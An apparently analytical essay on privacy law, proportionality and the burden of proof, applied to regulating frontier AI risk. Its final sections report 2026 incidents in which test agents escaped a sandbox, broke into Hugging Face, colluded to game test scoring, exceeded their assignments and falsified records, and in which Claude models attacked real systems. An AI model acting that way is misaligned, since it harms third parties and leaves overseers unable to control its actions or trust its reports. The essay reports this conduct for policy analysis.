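The federal police collected some 32,000 matches from across the country and compared them with other records, including a list of people with pilot's licences. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), the search had not identified any sleepers by the time the court ruled.

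A Moroccan student at Duisburg University had challenged the Düsseldorf order. State law allowed such a search only against a "present danger", meaning harm that has begun or is about to begin. The lower courts had found such a danger, reasoning that an attack would do so much damage that the mere possibility was enough. By six votes to two, the constitutional judges held that these rulings violated the student's right to control his personal data.

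The power to search passed the first three steps easily. The judges accepted that it was suitable even though such searches affect very many people and seldom produce useful intelligence, and they dealt with necessity in a couple of sentences. They objected at the last step. The police could combine almost any data that public or private bodies held, including data on religion, and come close to compiling complete personality profiles. The people affected had done nothing to prompt the search, which could stigmatise Muslims and make everyone more afraid to exercise their rights. Sleepers are also inconspicuous by definition, so the police were in effect searching for people who behaved normally.

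The judges required at least a concrete danger to justify an intrusion this serious. The danger had to be supported by facts, such as evidence that someone was preparing an attack. Neither the general threat of terrorism since September 11 nor tension abroad was enough.

The majority's reasoning matches the break-even formula up to a point. The graver the possible harm and the milder the intrusion, the less likely the harm needs to be, and courts should also consider the search's prospects of success. But however grave the harm, the majority required the authorities to have facts that make it sufficiently likely in the case at hand, a requirement that also blocks Pascal's mugging.

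The judges said that the constitution did not require a *present* danger, because a search takes so much work that one begun only then would usually come too late. A permanent danger, with harm likely at some point over a long period, could also suffice if the facts supporting it were compelling. In terms of the five questions about a risk, the police needed better evidence that an attack was coming, but a danger could be concrete without a known culprit. With solid evidence that somebody was preparing an attack, they could have searched the records of millions of innocent men.

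Justice Haas argued in dissent that the greater the possible damage, the less probability the police should have to show, and that the threat after September 11 was enough. She considered the intrusion minor because the authorities already held the data, a computer compared it in seconds, and nobody stood out among millions of records. She thought the number of people affected was irrelevant, since each person's burden was the same however many others shared it. She also thought that people are freer when the state protects them from fear.

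Haas's dissent offers little support for scanning chatbot conversations, though she had a point about the records that the police deleted without looking at them. She distinguished the records search from telephone surveillance, which is continuous and captures what people tell each other in confidence. Monitoring chatbot conversations is also continuous and also captures what people say in confidence, though they are talking to a machine.

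### What changed in 2016

Ten years later the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the federal police's powers to prevent terrorism by bugging homes, searching computers remotely and intercepting communications. The judges struck down or restricted many of the provisions but relaxed the requirement that the harm be foreseeable.

The judges held that legislators may authorise covert surveillance before there is a concrete danger if specific facts indicate an impending one. Normally the facts must show what type of incident might occur, that it would occur within a foreseeable time, and that particular people are involved whose identity is known well enough for the police to aim the surveillance mostly at them. The judges relaxed this test for terrorism because terrorists often plan far ahead, and many act alone and have no criminal record. The police may watch a person without knowing what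 kind of attack might occur or when, if the person's own conduct makes it likely that he will commit a terrorist act in the not too distant future. The judges' example was someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp abroad.

The police can thus make up for what they don't know about the event with what they know about the person. Under this rule, they might well be allowed to watch a chatbot user who says he wants to kill as many people as possible and asks how to grow a dangerous virus, even if he has named no target or date. A user who only asks about the virus would not qualify. Assumptions "based on general experience alone" and relatively vague signs of possible danger are still not enough. The search for sleepers would also fail this test, because the police had no facts about the conduct of any of the men.

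The judges also ruled that the authorities may never target what German lawyers call the core of private life, however great the public interest. The core includes a person's innermost feelings and confidential talk with a spouse, a doctor, a priest or a close friend. It does not include planning a crime, even when the planner confides in a friend. Many people now tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only those closest to them, though the judges, writing in 2016, had human confidants in mind.

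In a later ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) applied similar thresholds to the extended use of data that the authorities already hold. They need at least a "sufficiently identifiable danger" to use the data to prevent harm, and a suspicion based on specific facts to use it to prosecute a crime. So they cannot avoid the requirement by collecting data for one purpose and searching it later for another.

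### Keeping everyone's communications data

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on an even broader measure. A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the communications. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court declared the directive invalid because this duty went beyond what was strictly necessary. In *Tele2* (2016), it held that member states could not impose such a duty through their own laws either. According to the Court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), some governments worried that they had lost a tool they needed for national security.

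The judges objected mainly that the data had no connection to the aim. The duty covered practically the whole population, including people without even an indirect link to serious crime. The judges would have accepted narrower rules, for example ones covering only people whom objective evidence linked to serious crime, or only high-risk places such as airports.

In October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union made an exception for national security in *La Quadrature du Net and Others*. It held that a government may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if it has "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing that it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the government can renew it if the threat persists. A court or an independent body whose decision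 is binding must be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards are in place.

The judges also reasoned that when a country faces a threat of this kind, the threat itself supplies the missing connection between everyone's data and the aim. Their position is close to that of the German judges in 2006, since both courts allow a measure that covers millions of innocent people only if there is good evidence of a real threat.

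The exception is only one part of a scale that the judges set out in the same ruling:

| Measure | Whom it may cover | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping users' names and contact details | Everyone | That the aim is to fight crime, even minor crime, or protect public security |
| Keeping the IP addresses from which people connect | Everyone, for a limited time | That the aim is to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats |
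| Keeping or automatically analysing traffic and location data | Everyone, for a limited time | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable |
| Collecting traffic and location data in real time | Individuals | A valid reason to suspect the person of involvement in terrorism |

Identity records rank as the least intrusive because a name and address don't reveal whom a person talks to or what about. That strengthens the case for identifying customers of computing providers, although the ruling doesn't cover refusing service to people who fail the check.

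Conversation monitoring is harder to justify. The French law under review made companies screen all users' traffic and location data for patterns that might indicate terrorism. The judges called this a particularly serious intrusion, "regardless of how that data is used subsequently", so they would not have accepted Haas's view that a quick comparison by computer hardly matters. They also required the search criteria to be specific and reliable, and not based solely on sensitive characteristics such as religion. A person had to review every match before the authorities acted against anyone.

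All of this concerned data about communications. EU proposals on private messages would go further, because they involve scanning content. In *Schrems* (2015) the same court held that giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. A measure that does this cannot be justified by weighing it against the danger it is meant to address.

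The judges defined threats to national security as activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental political, economic or social structures, and an engineered pandemic could certainly do that. It is harder to show that an AI-enabled catastrophe is "foreseeable". Intelligence that a group was using a chatbot to develop a pathogen would very probably be enough. A general argument that models are getting better at biology probably would not, because the judges contrasted genuine threats with the "general risk" of disturbances, even serious ones.

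Governments can still use the exception to keep a temporary measure in place indefinitely when a threat persists, even though the judges said that retention must not become systematic. In October 2021, France ordered companies to keep everyone's data for a year, and it then renewed the order, citing the continuing threat of terrorism among other reasons.

### Bulk interception in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights applies a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and has been more permissive. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned the British intelligence agency GCHQ's bulk interception of international communications, including their content. The Grand Chamber held that states may use bulk interception to find threats to national security that they don't yet know about. It did not require reasonable suspicion against particular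 people, because bulk interception is meant to discover whom to suspect.

The judges required safeguards in place of suspicion. An independent body must approve the interception at the outset, officials must assess at each stage whether it is still necessary and proportionate, and there must be supervision and independent review afterwards. The safeguards matter more as the process moves from collecting messages to having an analyst read them. Britain lost the case because a government minister had approved the warrants, the applications did not state which categories of search terms the agency would use, and analysts could search for a particular person's communications without prior internal approval.

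Of the European rulings, this one would most help a government that wanted to scan chatbot conversations for unknown attackers. But the judges were thinking mainly of foreign intelligence, where a state cannot simply send the police to investigate. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also treats foreign intelligence as exceptional. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) allowed the foreign intelligence service to monitor communications abroad without specific suspicion, under strict conditions, though it also held that Germany's constitution protects foreigners in other countries against such surveillance. Scanning the conversations of a country's own residents is closer to the search for sleepers than to foreign intelligence.

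### Two American drug-testing cases

American courts face similar questions under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Officials normally need individualised suspicion, meaning some reason to suspect the person they search. Courts make an exception for "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement. In those cases they weigh the government's interest against the individual's privacy, much as European judges do at the last step of the proportionality test.

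In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered urine tests that the US Customs Service required of employees seeking jobs that involved intercepting drugs, carrying a gun or handling classified material. The service had no documented drug problem among its staff, but the justices upheld the tests for the first two groups by five votes to four. They sent the question of classified material back to a lower court. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that officers on the front line against smuggling needed "unimpeachable integrity and judgment" (Education Week, 1989). Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the government had not cited a single case in which an officer's drug use had led to any of the harms it feared.

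Eight years later, in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court decided the other way. Eight of the nine justices struck down a 1990 Georgia law that required candidates for governor, judge and various other state offices to show that they had tested negative for illegal drugs. Georgia had admitted that it had no reason to think its officials used drugs, and the majority found no "concrete danger" that would justify a departure from the usual rule. It also wrote that a proven drug problem was not always essential but would "shore up" the case for testing.

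The cases came out differently even though neither government had evidence of drug abuse. The customs officers carried guns and constantly dealt with smugglers who had reason to bribe or blackmail them. An officer's drug habit could plainly do harm, and supervisors could not watch officers in the field all day. Georgia's politicians did not usually perform dangerous tasks, and the press and their opponents already watched them closely. The test would also have caught few people, because candidates chose the date within a 30-day period and could stop taking drugs beforehand. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that Georgia's need for the test was "symbolic, not 'special'".

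Chief Justice Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, replied that colleagues and supervisors also watch customs officers, and that this had not been a reason to forbid testing in *Von Raab*. He was right that the scrutiny argument is weak on its own. The explanation of how harm would occur distinguishes the cases better. In *Von Raab* the likelihood of harm was unknown, but the mechanism was specific and the tests covered only applicants for sensitive jobs. Screening the staff who can copy a frontier model's parameters would resemble that case, but scanning every chatbot user would not, since most users hold no position from which they could do unusual harm.

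"Concrete danger" also means something less demanding in *Chandler* than in Germany. The justices wanted a hazard that was "real and not simply hypothetical", and they said that where the risk to public safety is "substantial and real", officials may search everyone, as they do at airports. Airport searches don't require evidence that someone is planning to attack a particular flight, but they do rest on a history of hijackings and bombings, whereas there is no history of AI-assisted pandemics.

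Under another limit on the special-needs exception, drug testing without suspicion is likely to be unconstitutional if its main purpose is law enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs*. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police. If the government ordered a scan of conversations to produce police referrals, the scan would face the same objection.

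### What can stand in for suspicion

When courts allow a general measure, they usually require other protections for people whom nobody suspects.

**A limited purpose.** The EU Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* that the police may not use data kept for national security to prosecute an ordinary crime. German authorities may use surveillance data for a new purpose only if that purpose is important enough to justify collecting the data again by similarly intrusive means. Without such a rule, a government could cite the danger of a pandemic to justify scanning conversations and then use the results to find drug dealers.

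The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* concerned data that the police keep in case they need it later. The court observed that a forecast about a person becomes less persuasive with time unless new facts support it, so the law must set an appropriate retention period. This reasoning fits forecasts about AI less well. A warning about a particular model may lose force after a year without incidents, but a warning about increasingly capable models may gain force as new ones come out.

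**Independent review.** Judges or an independent body must check the authorities' reasons, in many cases before the authorities act. This check is most useful when the reviewer has something definite to examine, such as the evidence for a planned attack or the search terms an agency wants to use. If a government relies on a general forecast of catastrophe, a judge has little to verify and will tend to defer to the government's experts.

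**Little discretion.** In *Skinner* (1989), the US Supreme Court upheld blood and urine tests for railway workers involved in serious accidents. It did not require a warrant, partly because the rules specified exactly when to test and left officials little discretion. Airport screening has the same advantage, because guards can't single out people they dislike when everyone goes through the scanner.

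American judges are more willing to uphold a measure if it treats everyone alike, whereas German and EU judges are less willing to uphold it the more people it affects. Both approaches make sense because they guard against different abuses. Uniform rules prevent officials from singling people out, but they do not stop a state from knowing too much about everyone. Conversation monitoring raises both dangers because it scans everyone's conversations and lets staff decide whom to report.

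Safeguards cannot always replace evidence of a threat. The EU judges require both for traffic data, while the Strasbourg judges accept safeguards alone for bulk interception. In 2006 the German majority suggested that a law might need a less definite danger if it were designed so that people suffered no notable disadvantage. It also saw no intrusion where the authorities collect data incidentally, for purely technical reasons, and delete it at once without a trace. A scan that deleted everything except a tiny number of serious matches would come closer to the second case than one that stored every conversation, though it would still search all of them.

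### Is resilience a milder alternative?

A measure is unnecessary if something less intrusive would work as well. For AI risks, a less intrusive option may be societal resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or recover from it quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against these risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning the models and restricting access to them.

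Resilience against a biological attack could mean faster vaccine production, cleaner indoor air and testing sewage for new pathogens. For cyberattacks, it could mean patching software promptly and keeping backups. Hardly any of this requires reading conversations or checking identities. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, ordinary criminals, and attackers who avoid monitoring by using open-weight models.

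But courts ask whether the alternative would be *equally* effective, and they rarely find that it would. In 2016 the German judges accepted each surveillance power as necessary because other measures could not replace it "in every case". A government could make the same argument for scanning conversations, since vaccines do not help the first victims of an attack or identify the attacker.

Resilience matters more at the last step, because it reduces the harm that an intrusive measure can prevent. An identity check that costs $1 billion and removes 1 per cent of a 1 per cent risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe just breaks even. If better vaccines and cleaner air would halve the damage, the check is worth only $500 million, half of what it costs. A government that has neglected resilience should not be able to use the resulting vulnerability as a permanent argument for surveillance.

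The main objection is that resilience may come too late. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but well over a million people had already died. Improving ventilation across a country could take decades. Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions change more slowly than AI capabilities. They therefore expect AI to affect society gradually, but their argument also implies that society will be slow to build its defences, and an attacker with a capable model could act before hospitals or building codes change.

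This objection is more serious the sooner a model could give an attacker decisive help, and estimates of when that could happen vary widely. If it could happen within a year or two, resilience alone would leave a dangerous gap in protection. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. A temporary measure fits this reasoning best. For example, a government could restrict access to a dangerous capability for two years while it built up vaccine capacity, and would have to show what it had built before renewing the restriction. For loss of control, the alternative is less clear, because nobody knows much about how a society would recover from an AI system actively resisting it.

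### Which of these rules bind companies

Most of these doctrines restrain only the state. The German judges describe fundamental rights as primarily the citizen's defence against the state, although German courts also consider them when interpreting the law between private parties. In *Chandler*, the U.S. Supreme Court called drug testing by private employers "a domain unguarded by Fourth Amendment constraints". The Fourth Amendment therefore does not require an American AI company that scans its users' conversations on its own initiative to show any danger, concrete or abstract.

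The position changes when a government gives the orders. Private telephone and internet companies stored the data in the EU cases, but the judges reviewed the laws that made them do it. In *Skinner* the US justices applied the Fourth Amendment even to tests that private railways were free not to carry out, because the government had done so much to encourage them. A law that required AI companies to scan conversations for the police would probably come under the same constitutional limits, and strong official pressure might too. (Separate rules apply to records that businesses such as banks and hotels must keep.)

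In the EU, companies also have direct duties under the General Data Protection Regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *La Quadrature du Net* that any processing of personal data must have a lawful basis and follow the regulation's principles. These include collecting data only for a stated purpose and only as much as that purpose requires. A company that relies on its own "legitimate interests" must also weigh them against its users' rights. This resembles the last step of proportionality, but the company does the weighing first, and a regulator or court might review the result only if someone complains or an investigation begins.

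## The burden of proof: who must show what before a regulator acts

A company usually knows far more about its product than the regulator reviewing it, but sometimes even the company cannot tell whether the product is dangerous. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It matters who carries the burden, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens until that evidence is available.

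The standard of proof matters as much as who carries the burden, though arguments about AI regulation tend to concentrate on the burden. Suppose a regulator's experts put the chance that a new model would seriously help a bioterrorist at 20 per cent. If the regulator must show that the danger is more likely than not, it cannot stop the release. Moving the burden to the developer under the same standard changes nothing, because the developer can show that the model is 80 per cent likely to be safe. But if the developer must show that the model is at least 95 per cent likely to be safe, it cannot release the model.

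A sensible standard of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *R* the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *H* the loss from halting a harmless one. Halting is the better choice if *p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, the ordinary standard in civil courts. The threshold falls to 5 per cent if releasing a dangerous model would be nineteen times as bad as halting a harmless one.

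Inquiries can take years. In the meantime, either the public bears the risk or the company goes without sales, and whoever benefits from the delay has little reason to hurry the inquiry along.

### Drugs, leaded petrol and benzene

Drug makers carry an unusually heavy burden of proof. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Sales could begin if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a fixed period.

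In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly asked for better safety data. The company could not provide it, so the drug was still off the American market when doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Kelsey had not known about the defects when she began asking. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

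This arrangement is workable because clinical trials, which compare patients who receive a drug with patients who don't, can usually show whether it is safe and effective. Waiting for trial results harms patients who would have benefited from the drug, so in emergencies the FDA can accept weaker evidence if the likely benefits outweigh the likely risks. Nobody can run a controlled trial of a pandemic or of an AI system escaping human control, so an equally strict rule for frontier models could amount to a permanent ban.

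Polluting products are normally already on sale, and the regulator has to make the case against them. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The law allowed it to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Lead was a known poison, but people also absorbed it from food, water and paint, and no study had cleanly isolated the harm from car exhaust. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm.

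In March 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rules by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger precedes actual harm, and that an agency that always waited for certainty could only react to damage already done. The agency could rely on incomplete studies, trends and theoretical projections if it explained its reasoning, and it could accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be greater. Reducing the lead in petrol later provided much of the missing evidence. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in leaded petrol.

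The US Supreme Court was stricter in the Benzene case of July 1980. Benzene, an industrial chemical, was known to cause leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, and in 1978 it cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it considered feasible. The justices struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality that the agency must first show that a "significant risk" more likely than not existed. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions.

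Justice Marshall objected in dissent that scientists could not yet produce the figures, so the uncertainty would leave workers at risk. The old limit stayed in force until 1987, when the agency reintroduced the limit of 1 part per million. By then it estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the risk in Stevens's example. Marshall was right that waiting would endanger workers, but the agency's original reasoning would have justified the costliest feasible limit for any carcinogen, however small the risk.

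The evidence that models could help people make biological weapons might satisfy both the *Ethyl* and *Pfizer* standards. The Benzene standard would be much harder to meet. Meeting it for loss of control would probably be impossible at present because forecasters disagree so widely.

### Three days in March 2019

Regulators with nearly the same evidence can also disagree about whether it justifies acting. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were almost new and crashed shortly after take-off. At first, nobody knew whether the two crashes had the same cause.

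China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, citing its policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards and the similarities between the crashes. Britain followed on 12 March. Its regulator said it was stopping flights as a precaution because it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. The EU's regulator suspended flights the same day. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that evening that its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data that pointed to a link between the two flights.

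China grounded the planes because the two crashes looked alike, and Britain did so because it lacked information. The FAA waited for signs that the crashes shared a mechanism. The FAA's two extra days did no harm, but its earlier delay was more serious. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. The risk was already specific, because the design was known and a mechanism was suspected, even though nobody could say which flight would crash.

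Once the FAA had grounded the plane, the burden moved to Boeing, which had to show that its repairs worked before American airlines could fly the MAX again. That took until November 2020. A temporary halt that requires only modest evidence may therefore last a very long time if the company then has to prove that the product is safe.

### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in the February 2026 edition of their safety report. AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. As Inside Privacy notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it leaves open who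 should bear the burden of proof until better evidence is available.

Rishi Bommasani, the California report's first author, has made the best-known case for evidence-based AI policy. In 2024 he and sixteen co-authors wrote that when governments adopt "highly committal" policies, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. He and a larger group developed the argument in 2025, pointing out that what counts as evidence depends on the field. Health officials want randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical forecasts. The group divided AI's risks into those that already do harm, such as scams and sexual images made without consent, and those with only partial evidence, including biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

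They wanted governments to act before the second group of risks materialised, by encouraging testing before release, requiring companies to disclose more, tracking harms after release, and protecting independent researchers who break a company's terms of service in good faith. They also wanted governments to intervene at the points in the chain where the evidence for a remedy is strongest. For example, checks by sellers of biological materials can stop an attacker whether or not a chatbot helped him.

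In reply to the 2024 article, Casper and colleagues argued that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues also compared demands for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and complained that five of the article's seventeen authors had commercial ties that it did not list. The 2025 article does list such ties. Commercial interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

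In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information at little cost. They list fifteen process rules, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States one.

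The two groups therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want governments to make companies produce evidence, and neither explains what a regulator should do if the evidence is still inconclusive after companies have produced it. (If-then commitments, which fix the consequences of a test result in advance, are one attempt at an answer.)

The distinction is also hard to apply to intrusive measures. Scanning conversations would produce a lot of evidence about misuse, and identifying the customers of computing providers is largely record-keeping, so both look like process regulation. Casper and colleagues defend process rules on the ground that a company covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. That defence doesn't apply when a stranger reads a user's messages.

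### What does a model add?

Many opponents of early regulation ask for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If a textbook explains a procedure equally well, a chatbot that repeats it gives an attacker little extra help. The test is reasonable, and Bommasani and his co-authors also recommend it, but its result depends heavily on what the model is compared with.

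Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each release looks fairly harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the attacker's chance of success is about 2.6 times (1.1^10) what it was at the start. To measure how much danger AI has added overall, a regulator should therefore compare a model with the tools people had before AI. But a regulator deciding whether to halt one model has to estimate how much safer the halt would make people, given the models that attackers can already use. That gain could be very small even when the total danger is large.

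Comparing AI systems with existing tools is less helpful for loss of control. A search engine does not break into another company's computers on its own, so there is no existing tool whose risk can be subtracted, and nearly all of the risk is marginal.

### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried both kinds of regulation. SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have required developers to be able to switch off the models they controlled, and it would have put duties on companies that supply computing power.

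Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) were mixed, although people often cite the veto as a demand for proof of harm. He agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions. He wrote that any framework should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

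Newsom's point about small models was sound. He also preferred to look at how people use a model, but this is less convincing as a protection against catastrophe, because a model can do damage before anyone has put it to use, as happened in July 2026.

Newsom also announced that he would work with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and others on the analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The resulting working group produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

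SB 53 is mostly process regulation. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. So it also covers only the largest models, the feature Newsom had criticised the year before, though it demands much less of them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, sets out several duties for these large developers:

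- They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it, and they must follow it.
- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential.
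- They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also applies a version of the marginal-risk test by excluding the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad category of AI model that includes chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, which prevents the gradual drift in the example of the ten releases.

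Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the person who decides. SB 53 puts the burden of producing evidence on companies. It does not make them persuade anyone that a model is safe before releasing it, and the companies choose their own thresholds for danger. Such a law needs little evidence of danger to justify it, because it demands little of a large company and nothing of users.

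The law uses imminent danger as a test only once. Developers have only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that could soon kill or badly injure someone. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already suffered harm: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that the developer set out to provoke in a test. A near miss without deception can therefore fall outside the reporting duty, however alarming it was.

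*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. The fines are also small. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

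### The models that left their tests

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

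*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, gives the fullest independent account. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment but still took part. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined, agents falsified their own records in small ways.

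Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more material than the three of them could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the report discloses any omission important to their conclusions. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the main finding, which OpenAI does not dispute.

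Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September 2026. Its testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

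KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes this kind of evaluation. The first reason rules out three of the four categories of incident. The second is doubtful, because the law excludes only deception that a test was designed to elicit, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The falsified records that Wijk and colleagues later found could count as deception outside that exclusion, but the state would still have to show that they demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law was written to alert officials to risks early, but it left unclear whether OpenAI had to report one of the clearest warnings so far.

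### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which both predate SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

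OpenAI's reply may help it in court, where the state has to prove what this particular company did wrong. In a policy debate, however, the reply supports regulation, because a problem that every lab shares is a reason for a rule that covers them all.

The word "foreseeable" connects the suit to the dispute about evidence. The state argues that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and so should have guarded against one. On this argument, a general warning can create a duty to take precautions before anyone knows which model will cause harm or when. But a company that expects its own warnings to appear in a complaint may issue fewer of them. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers already advise companies not to write down the dangers they discover, because opponents may use the documents in court. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem, since a company can't then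 protect itself by keeping quiet.

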